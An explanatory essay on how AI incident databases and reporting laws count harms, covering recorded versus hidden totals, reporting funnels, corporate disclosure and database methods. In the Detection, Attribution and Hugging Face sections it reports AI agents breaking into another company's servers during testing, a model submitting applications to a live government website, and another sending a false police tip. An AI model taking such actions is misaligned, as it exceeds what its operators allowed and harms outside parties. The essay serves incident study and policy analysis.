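# Counting verified AI incidents or estimating the hidden total

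## What a count of AI incidents measures

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in actual harm, such as a self-driving car hitting a cyclist, or a fraudster cloning a woman's voice and persuading her father to empty his bank account. Several organisations keep public lists of these events. Human editors compile one of the best known, the AI Incident Database, from documents that contributors submit. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs another, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and uses software to find events in news reports from around the world.

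The total on such a list is a *recorded count*, C, which is the number of incidents somebody entered for a given period. The *hidden total*, N, is the number that happened in that period, whether or not anyone recorded them. Anyone can look up C, but for most kinds of AI harm nobody knows N, and the two need not rise and fall together. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, expect many readers of incident data to conclude that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

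### What goes on the list

The requirement of actual harm comes from the OECD. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) count an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They call an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard". Hazards include *near misses*, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

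*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the database's manual for editors, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, editors can include the event as a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually leave the event out because a built-in safeguard worked. In aviation, by contrast, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an "incident" only raises the risk of an accident, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out (McGregor, 2020, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*).

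These choices change the totals a good deal. In one set of 100 entries from the AI Incident Database, annotators marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. A count of "100 incidents" from that set may therefore include as few as 41 harms.

A *report* is a single document about an incident, such as a news article, a court filing or a complaint. One incident can have many reports. The founding paper of the AI Incident Database mentions 18 on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, all filed under one incident number. By 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Counting reports therefore comes closer to measuring public interest than harm.

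One incident can also contain many harms. Paeth and colleagues, who edit the database, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families, and many children ended up in foster care. This could reasonably be counted as one incident or as one per family, and a total means little until its compilers have chosen. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, had the same problem when they searched the database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025. Using a language model to read the entries, they estimated that these contained between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all from two entries about large groups of users or chatbots. The range is doubtful, because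 one of those two entries relies on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and not all of those users were failed by a chatbot. Still, it shows that a count of harms can be far larger than a count of entries.

### What "verified" can mean

People who ask for verified incidents may mean any of three standards. An *alleged* incident is one that somebody has publicly claimed. It becomes *corroborated* when independent evidence, or an admission by the party responsible, supports the claim. It becomes *officially established* when a court, regulator or other investigating body makes a finding. A *confirmed count* is a recorded count that includes only incidents that meet a stated standard of this kind, so the same list can yield several confirmed counts.

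Atherton and McGregor make similar distinctions in their rules for wording. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for a claim in a pending lawsuit. If a company admits an event, editors state the event plainly but stay cautious about any disputed part of the cause or harm. If a court or regulator finds a violation, editors state the finding. After a settlement without an admission, they describe the wrongdoing as alleged, so a case can end in a large payment and still meet only the lowest standard.

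It also matters which claim somebody has verified. After a crash, the parties may agree that the car hit the wall but dispute whether the driving software was on, or whether a human driver would have hit the wall too. The database's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. That is a sensible test for inclusion, but the editors judge the answer from public documents rather than by investigating the incident.

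Neither of the two large trackers is strictly a count of confirmed incidents. Atherton and McGregor write that the database does not independently judge every factual claim. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* likewise states that the organisation does not independently verify the news it draws on, though it plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities.

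### The arithmetic of a recorded count

Four quantities link the harm in the world to the number on the list:

**C = E × r × p + F**

In a hypothetical town, people make 200,000 bicycle trips a year. This is the *exposure*, E, the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. One trip in 1,000 ends in an injury. This is the *base rate*, r, the true number of incidents per unit of exposure. The hidden total is therefore N = E × r, or 200 injuries. Most injured riders treat themselves at home, and only one in ten injuries reaches the police log. This 10% is the *reporting rate*, p, the share of true incidents that are recorded, and it produces 20 entries. The log also contains three false or duplicate entries, F, because two officers logged the same crash and a clerk filed two skateboard falls under bicycles. These bring the recorded count to 23, compared with the true total of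 200.

The equation is true by definition, so no data could refute it. It is useful for keeping track of assumptions, because anyone who draws a conclusion about harm from C has, knowingly or not, assumed something about the other terms. Mengesha et al. and Abraham et al. both explain, without the equation, that a raw count mixes how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and how readily people notice and report the harm.

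For AI, exposure might be miles driven, conversations held or loan applications scored. Growth in exposure alone can raise the count, even if nothing gets more dangerous. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, call an increase in AI incidents "inevitable" as deployment spreads. People who ask whether a technology is getting safer are usually asking about the base rate. Aviation has long published such rates, and McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970, adjusted for the miles passengers travel.

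The reporting rate, p, depends on how often somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI had a part in it and leaves a record that an editor later finds and accepts. It is also an average over very different events. A fatal robotaxi crash will almost certainly make the news, but someone wrongly refused a loan because of a scoring model may never learn that a model was involved.

F can outweigh the other terms. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for four days, and according to its documentation, later articles are likely to end up as separate events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and got 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and "composite narratives", which are stories about a general pattern rather than a particular event, one individual case remained for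 2024 and three for 2025.

What belongs in F depends on what the count is meant to include. A narrowly avoided collision is a false entry if the count covers only harms, but a correct one if it also covers near misses.

A recorded count is often called a *lower bound*, meaning a figure that the true number cannot fall below. The true entries alone are always a lower bound, but the whole count is one only if the false entries do not outnumber the real incidents that the list missed, that is, if F ≤ N × (1 − p). In the bicycle town the police missed 180 injuries and made three bad entries, so 23 is a lower bound. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the same holds for most AI harms, because so many go unreported that even a list with some overcounting probably falls below the true number. That seems right for broad categories, but it is less safe to assume for a narrow, heavily publicised one,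 where the press may find most of the cases and the software may enter each of them several times.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI product has 100 million uses in its first year and causes 10 harms per million uses, and 5% of those harms reach a public database. In the second year it has 300 million uses. Its makers have improved it, so it now causes 6 harms per million uses, but journalists have started paying attention and 10% of harms reach the database. The editors make no mistakes in either year, so F is zero.

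| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (E) | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
| Harms per million uses (r) | 10 | 6 | × 0.6 |
| Harms (N = E × r) | 1,000 | 1,800 | × 1.8 |
| Share reported (p) | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Records (C) | 50 | 180 | × 3.6 |

Between the two years, the count rises 3.6-fold, harm rises 1.8-fold and the base rate falls by 40%. A headline saying that recorded incidents have more than tripled would be accurate, and so would the company's claim that its product has become much safer to use. Readers would not learn from either statement that 800 more people were harmed in the second year than in the first, assuming one person per harm.

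Correcting for only one of the factors can make the result less accurate. An analyst who divides the records by usage would get 0.5 records per million uses in the first year and 0.6 in the second. That looks like a 20% rise in danger, but the danger fell by 40%. The figure rose because the reporting rate doubled. Another analyst might know from a careful study of year 1 that only one harm in 20 gets recorded, and so scale up the count by 20. This factor, 1/p, is the *multiplier*. Using 20 for the second year as well gives 3,600 harms, twice the true number, because the correct multiplier has dropped to 10.

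Nobody could work out the table from the records alone, because other changes would also take the database from 50 records to 180. If usage stayed at 100 million and reporting at 5%, but the product got worse and caused 36 harms per million, the hidden total in year 2 would be 3,600. If the product and its use stayed the same and the reporting rate rose from 5% to 18%, the hidden total would be 1,000. Choosing between these explanations takes outside information about use or reporting.

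### Two approaches to the gap

One response is to publish only incidents that someone can document. Each entry then describes a specific event that a company can dispute and an engineer can learn from. McGregor designed the AI Incident Database to show what can go wrong when someone deploys a given system, and for that purpose one well-documented failure is more useful than a good estimate of the total. He also argued that once people list and share bad outcomes, a company can no longer plead ignorance of them. Courts and regulators also need this kind of evidence to decide particular cases. The drawback is that the total omits harms nobody documented, so readers can easily mistake a category with no entries for a safe one.

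The other response is to estimate how many incidents happened, including those nobody saw. Its advocates borrow from public health, where agencies have always had to act without a complete list of infections. Abraham and colleagues argue that decisions about AI cannot wait for perfect data either. On this view, a published total that omits 95% of cases is itself a misleading estimate, because readers will treat it as an estimate of the true total. But nobody can list the individual events behind an estimate of 1,800, and a wrong assumption about p or r directly distorts the result. Mengesha and colleagues accept these limits and say that analysts should decline to give an estimate if experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

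Most trackers fall between counting only verified incidents and estimating the hidden total. The AI Incident Database accepts allegations and near harms, so it is looser than a register of proven cases, but its editors do not estimate what they have missed. The OECD describes the contents of its monitor as probably only a subset of all incidents and hazards. McGregor, who wrote the database's founding paper and co-wrote its current guide, is also an author of both the Mengesha and the Abraham papers on estimation. The guide tells researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible figure for exposure and a clear account of the bias in coverage.

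## How harms go unreported

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a public database as a funnel with six filters, and a harm has to pass every one of them to count towards the reporting rate, p:

- Detection: the harm happens and somebody can notice it.
- Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
- Recording: somebody makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
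- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The capture and scope filters depend on how each database works. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database, for example, send in articles they happened to read, so a harm that only a small local paper covered may never reach the editors. The other four filters apply before any editor gets involved.

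### How the losses multiply

If each of the six filters passes 70% of the harms that reach it, about 12% of harms get through all six (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). Losing 30% at each stage therefore means losing about 88% overall.

That calculation only works if each 70% refers to the harms that passed the earlier filters. Suppose that half of all harms are conspicuous and pass each filter 95% of the time, while the other half are obscure and pass each one 45% of the time. Averaged over all harms, every filter still passes 70%, but 37% of harms reach the database, and 99% of the entries come from the conspicuous half. An analyst who measured the average for each filter separately and multiplied the results would badly misestimate the total and miss how few obscure harms the database contains.

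Mengesha and colleagues expect this imbalance. Journalists prefer dramatic events, databases rely heavily on English sources, and victims with money and confidence are more likely to be heard. Several of these biases often work against the same harm. A fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates will almost certainly be recorded. Cases of algorithmic bias that end up in court have a moderate chance, as do terrorism-related incidents, which governments may suppress for national security reasons. They rank lowest a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. Nobody has the resources to bring a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

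The pass rates below are invented, but they show what such differences do to a database.

| Filter | Fatal robotaxi crash | Unfair credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 5% |
| Attribution | 95% | 20% |
| Recording | 100% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 95% | 10% |
| Capture | 95% | 20% |
| Scope | 100% | 90% |
| Share that reaches the database | 86% | 0.009% |

If there were 100 crashes and 100,000 unfair credit scores, the database would hold 86 crashes and 9 credit cases. Crashes would look almost ten times as common, although the credit harms outnumber them a thousand to one. A law that forced lenders to disclose every case on record would raise the number of credit cases in the database from 9 to 90. The rest would stay hidden, mostly because nobody had noticed them or connected them to a model.

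### Detection

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that once the case was public, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic disclosed four between July 30 and September 9, and Meta and Google also confirmed cases. The speed suggests that these companies already had the evidence in their records but had not looked for it. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, the recorded count of these incidents might still be zero.

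*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form but instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's live website in May and August. Anthropic disclosed the episode in October. The department processed none of the applications, so a database that requires actual harm might class it as a near miss.

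Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Legal deadlines do little to shorten this kind of delay, because they usually start when a company discovers the incident.

Anthropic could at least search its own records. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run the model on their own computer, and the developer may not see anything it does. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model, not just the one that trained it.

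### Attribution

KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. During those days, the harm was known and recorded but not linked to the system responsible. If OpenAI had never made the connection, the event might have remained an unexplained break-in or an attack by an unknown party's AI. The case also shows that harms do not always reach the filters in the order listed, since this one was recorded before it was attributed.

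Even when people know that AI was involved, they may not know whose AI it was. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tried to match 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database, dated from 2019 to 2026, to the companies behind them. In 398 cases the entry named only an individual or a generic actor, and in another 400 they could not identify the organisation with enough confidence. Although these incidents had already passed all six filters, the researchers could not confidently link more than half of them to a company that could explain what went wrong.

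Harm is easiest to attribute to an AI system when the system is visible and no human acts between it and the harm, as with a driverless car. Attribution is much harder when a model only supplies a score and an employee signs the refusal letter. Someone who receives a single refusal cannot compare it with thousands of others, which is often the only way to see the pattern.

### Recording

The chatbot case that Mengesha and colleagues studied has the widest gap between estimated and recorded harms. They searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides. They estimated that in about 2.4 million conversations that year, a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.

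They based the estimate on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to American users of all chatbots, which gave roughly 4 million conversations over the year. They then assumed, from OpenAI's published test results, that the chatbot responded badly in 60% of them.

The estimate is rough and may well be too high, because OpenAI's tests used conversations it described as challenging, and models usually do better on ordinary ones. The estimate also counts conversations with bad replies, while the two entries record deaths, so the comparison does not mean that two suicides were recorded out of 2.4 million. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be 24,000 such conversations, compared with two entries.

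Most of these conversations probably get lost at the recording stage. A company may store the text of a chat, but it has no record of a harm until a person or a program reads the chat and classifies it. The user cannot do this, and relatives may learn of the conversation only after a death, if at all. A company that deletes its logs after a month also cannot search the deleted chats for a kind of failure it learns about later.

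### Disclosure

Whoever holds the record of a harm may prefer to keep it private. Victims often don't report what happened to them. By one American estimate, only 4.8% of victims of mass-market scams complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Companies have stronger reasons to keep quiet, such as concern about lawsuits, regulators and their share price. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that both developers and users of AI systems report too little.

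Two recent studies measured how much companies listed on American stock exchanges disclose in their required filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These companies must tell investors about *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and can face liability for misleading statements.

Chincholikar and Chawla could link 307 of their database entries to 21 listed companies, and more than half involved Alphabet or Meta. For each incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed over the next 12 months. The company identified the incident in four cases (1.3%). In three more, it reported a lawsuit or another legal consequence without describing the incident. In 278 cases it discussed the same kind of technology or harm only in general terms, and in the remaining 22 they found nothing related.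 To check their search, they read all the relevant filings in full for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosure they had missed.

The few disclosed incidents mostly involved large losses or formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from Cruise, its robotaxi business. The authors found no link between severity and disclosure, but with only seven disclosed cases they could easily have missed one.

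This doesn't mean the companies broke the law. Most individual AI incidents are probably too small to matter to an investor in Alphabet. The authors also left out press releases, blog posts and calls with investors, so a company may have discussed an incident openly there.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied an easier test by checking whether a company had disclosed just the type of risk behind an incident, such as privacy violations or false information, either before the incident or in the next regular filing. They compared 1,901 incidents with the filings, using language models to classify the texts, with human checks. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed the risk type at either time. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

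The gap was much larger for some harms than for others. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for 2% of what the authors call social system harms, such as damage to democratic processes or to the information people rely on. In November 2024, for example, independent news organisations in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed how its search engine ranks pages. No filing by Alphabet mentioned that kind of risk. The authors' explanation is that individual victims of discrimination or a privacy breach can sue, which turns their harm into a cost for the company, while harms spread over a whole society rarely give anyone a legal claim.

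Companies have become more open about types of risk. The share of incidents whose type never appeared in the company's warnings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But only 1% of incidents led a company to add anything specific about the event to its existing warnings.

The two studies reach similar figures for incidents that companies report themselves, but they are not independent, because both draw on the AI Incident Database. Neither can be used to estimate what share of all AI harms companies keep to themselves, since every incident they cover was already public. They show that the public record depends almost entirely on journalists, victims and researchers, and that investors' documents would do little to replace these sources. The studies also leave out private companies, although OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

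### What the law makes reportable

Governments can change which incidents companies disclose by requiring them to report. The main rules differ in what they cover, and very little of what companies report reaches the public.

| Rule | What to report | To whom | Public? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | National authorities | No duty to publish | Original start August 2026; the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules |
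| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | EU AI Office | No duty to publish | In force since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential; anonymised summaries from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents with frontier models | State authorities | No duty to publish | Starts January 2027 |
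| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near misses | The three agencies | No duty to publish | Voluntary |

The European rules are the broadest. "High-risk" systems include many used in areas such as hiring and credit, while the systemic-risk rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues still find the definition of a serious incident too narrow, because it leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Reports also go to different parts of the EU system, and no office has to combine them into one total. It is unclear how far Article 73 binds companies yet, because it depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone.

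California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, that causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A California State Assembly analysis puts the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A single suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally count as a critical safety incident, and neither would unfair credit scores.

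Developers have 15 days to report, and large ones that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Members of the public can report too. But nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request, CalMatters (2025) explained. The state will share them with the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information.

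New York's law resembles California's, but its duties do not begin until January 2027. In May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports. That list is now incomplete, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier AI. The list arguably should have included China too, where 2023 rules require providers of generative AI to inform the authorities when they detect illegal content or misuse, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

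In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. Hoefer reports that the agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator had set. A control near miss falls short of that but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An event does not count as a control incident if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving.

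This definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company, so some control incidents will not be AI incidents in the usual sense. It also excludes most AI incidents, such as voice-clone fraud. Adding the agencies' figures to a public database's total would combine counts of two different kinds of events.

The White House's task force on advanced AI used stronger language in October, saying that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. It put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

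### The Hugging Face incident as a test of the rules

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the July break-in, but California officials decided that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. That fits the definition, which usually excludes an attack on another company's servers that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

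By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had subpoenaed the company by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued on November 16 and said OpenAI's poor security practices had made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Although the state sued over the attack, it had been too minor to require a report under SB 53, so a count of those reports would omit it.

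In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, Zaheed Kara uses the case to argue for broader rules. Kara would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and governments would require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions back to it. These two changes address recording and attribution, which a lower reporting threshold alone would not improve. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to plan and carry out repairs, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

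Kara also proposes a trial of *safe harbours*, which give a company some legal protection if it reports early and candidly. A good incident report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when, and Hoefer points out that the same information could help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor build a case against the company. California's lawsuit concerns OpenAI's security rather than its decision to disclose, but a lawyer advising the next company will notice that the lawsuit followed the disclosure. Matias and Zhang think New York's RAISE Act similarly gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

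IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends safe harbours. Research from other safety-critical fields, cited by Chincholikar and Chawla, gives them some support. It found that the number of recorded incidents depended heavily on incentives and on whether people could report in confidence or without punishment. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine such industries and treats voluntary channels and mandatory thresholds as separate design choices, so a government could use both.

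If a safe harbour protects a company that reports an incident from liability for the harm itself, victims lose a remedy and the company has less reason to be careful. A narrower version would keep the report out of court but leave the company liable on other evidence. This seems better, although it gives companies less protection.

Confidentiality also has a drawback, because publicity can itself reduce harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Confidential reports may teach regulators more about what goes wrong, but they don't help the public put pressure on companies. They also add nothing to the public databases, so p could rise sharply in a government's files while the published count stayed the same.

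## How incident databases turn reports into counts

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own incidents. Eight years later, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says this has not happened as he hoped, partly because companies fear lawsuits. Public trackers therefore start from information that is already public, mostly news stories. Four of the best-known trackers work as follows.

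| Tracker | Where the material comes from | Who decides what counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Documents that contributors submit | Human editors | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News articles | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public submissions | Human reviewers | 905 incidents (May 2024) |
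| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | Language models | No incidents of its own |

The 2026 figures come from Mengesha and colleagues. The figure for AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) comes from Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, and is probably well out of date.

The size of an incident database is easy to get wrong because each entry's ID number looks like a running total. When AIAAIC held 905 incidents, its IDs had already reached at least 1449, so anyone who took the latest ID for the total would have overstated it by at least 60%. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's home page showed an incident numbered 1697 and a report numbered 7977, but readers couldn't tell from these IDs how many incidents or reports the database held.

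### The AI Incident Database

A contributor submits a document, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the definition. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. Two years earlier, Agarwal and Nene found that four people had submitted about half of the incidents. One of them, Daniel Atherton, who is also an editor, had submitted 23%. The total therefore depends partly on how much time a few people have, and it would probably fall if one of them took six months off, even if the number of harms stayed the same.

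Contributors also find old cases. In September 2026 the editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in October 2022 for using a licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife. In the same week they added a knife attack on three children in Zürich in October 2024, after a news report on the trial described how the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it. The totals for 2022 and 2024 were still growing. The reporting-lag chart on the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page measures the time from an incident to its first published report. Local news covered the Kansas arrest straight away, so the chart would miss the nearly four years before the case entered the database.

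The evidence behind the entries varies a good deal, even among those on the home page that month:

- A former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty to using confidential police databases to track a woman and her partners. The entry's title says he "reportedly" used a licence-plate reader system to do it.
- Police in Vero Beach, Florida, arrested a man on suspicion of making and distributing sexual images of women with AI. The title says "allegedly".
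- An Australian patient told a broadcaster that an AI note-taking tool had added a false claim of illegal drug use to her medical record.

Each of these adds one to the total, although the evidence ranges from a guilty plea to a patient's account in the press. The guilty plea also shows that the evidence of harm can be stronger than the evidence of the AI system's role.

The number of reports is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. In the AI Incident Database's *large language model developers* category, one entry with 26 reports concerns two lawyers for the businessman Mike Lindell, who filed a brief with nearly 30 defective or invented citations. According to the database, the judge fined them $3,000 each and cited either improper use of AI or gross carelessness, so the fine alone doesn't establish that AI caused the errors. Another entry, about a patent case in Kansas, rests on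 a single Reuters story, in which Reuters states plainly that AI generated the false quotations and citations for which a judge fined the lawyers. The Kansas entry may therefore have stronger evidence that AI was involved, even though it has only one report.

The editors' criteria for accepting incidents also change. McGregor writes that the database "still constantly refines" them. That is sensible for a catalogue of new kinds of failure, but editors may therefore have applied different tests to events in 2019 and in 2026.

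### The OECD monitor

The OECD's incident monitor draws on a news-monitoring platform that groups articles about the same event. Language models then classify each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. Nobody has to submit reports, which helps to explain why the monitor holds six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database.

Duplicates are another reason, since coverage of a serious case can continue long after the software's four-day window has closed. Suppose a man dies in January after long conversations with a chatbot, his family sues in March, and the company settles the following year. If newspapers cover each stage, the database may count one death as three incidents. A feature about chatbots and teenage suicide may add a fourth, even if it reports no new case.

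The opposite error is more common in the AI Incident Database, because its editors sometimes combine several events in one entry. Paeth and colleagues mention an entry about a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Other entries each describe a single Tesla crash. Someone who adds up the entries gives the investigation the same weight as one pile-up in a tunnel, and may also count a crash twice if it appears both in the investigation and in its own entry.

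One tracker tends to split events and the other sometimes merges them, so the gap between 9,218 and 1,460 doesn't reliably show which covers more of the world's AI harm. Outsiders also can't easily clean up the OECD's larger figure, because the OECD offers no bulk download. Mengesha and colleagues had to export results in batches of up to 100 and combine them. The AI Incident Database publishes a weekly copy of all its data, so anyone can look for duplicates and recount.

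### AIAAIC

Like the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. But it also accepts "controversies", so its total covers more than harm. Its entries from early 2024 include Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, OpenAI using YouTube videos to train a model, and scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene judge that the journal case does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident, and that the two training cases may qualify, depending on the definition. All three may deserve public attention, but treating the total as a count of harms would group them with injuries.

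The AIAAIC repository defines an incident as an event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. On a strict reading, a harm that nobody publicised is not an incident, so there is no hidden total to estimate. Anyone who wants to extrapolate from AIAAIC's figures to unpublicised harms therefore needs a different definition.

The entries also reflect where the news comes from. In May 2024, 47% of them listed the United States alone as the country concerned. India had 2.3%, although its population is about four times as large. Some of that difference must come from different levels of AI use, but the data cannot show how much. AIAAIC keeps its contributors' details private and gives only premium members access to its data on harms, which makes its totals harder to check.

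### The MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the incidents reported in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. The database is its only source, so the tracker repeats every duplicate and omission in it. A rise in the tracker's count therefore doesn't independently confirm a rise in the database's.

The tracker's labels can also lead to miscounts. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, each rated from negligible to catastrophic. An incident can cause several types of harm, so adding the categories together counts some incidents more than once. The "negligible" level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Because the tracker rates incidents one at a time, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs. MIT advises readers to treat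 trends in the data as indicative and to check them by other means.

### What one entry stands for

Editors must decide where one incident ends and the next begins, and Paeth and colleagues describe several cases with no clearly right choice. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and another for Russia's use of AI in disinformation campaigns to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Those campaigns may have involved many fakes, but they count as one incident. Editors often want to separate such events, but journalists tend to combine them into one story and leave out the details that separate entries would need.

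Some entries describe harms that nobody can trace to a particular person. In one, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any viewer was harmed, though the effect on public debate might still be serious. A count of injured people would omit this incident, while a count of harms to society would have to include it with no sensible way to measure its size.

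A widely used product can fail thousands of people in almost the same way. The database calls an incident a *variant* if it has the same cause, similar harm and the same AI systems as one already on record, and lists it under the existing entry. This keeps the catalogue readable, and an engineer who wants to prevent a failure may need only one good example. But a chatbot could give the same dangerous answer to another thousand users without adding to the number of incidents.

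The search by Mengesha and colleagues for self-harm cases involving chatbots shows how much such choices can change a total. All the figures below concern the same question about American users in 2025.

| What the analyst counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 77 |
| Individual cases behind them | 3 |
| Harms in those cases | 4 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 12 |
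| Entries about an individual case | 6 |
| Harms described in all 12 entries | 10,014–110,025 |

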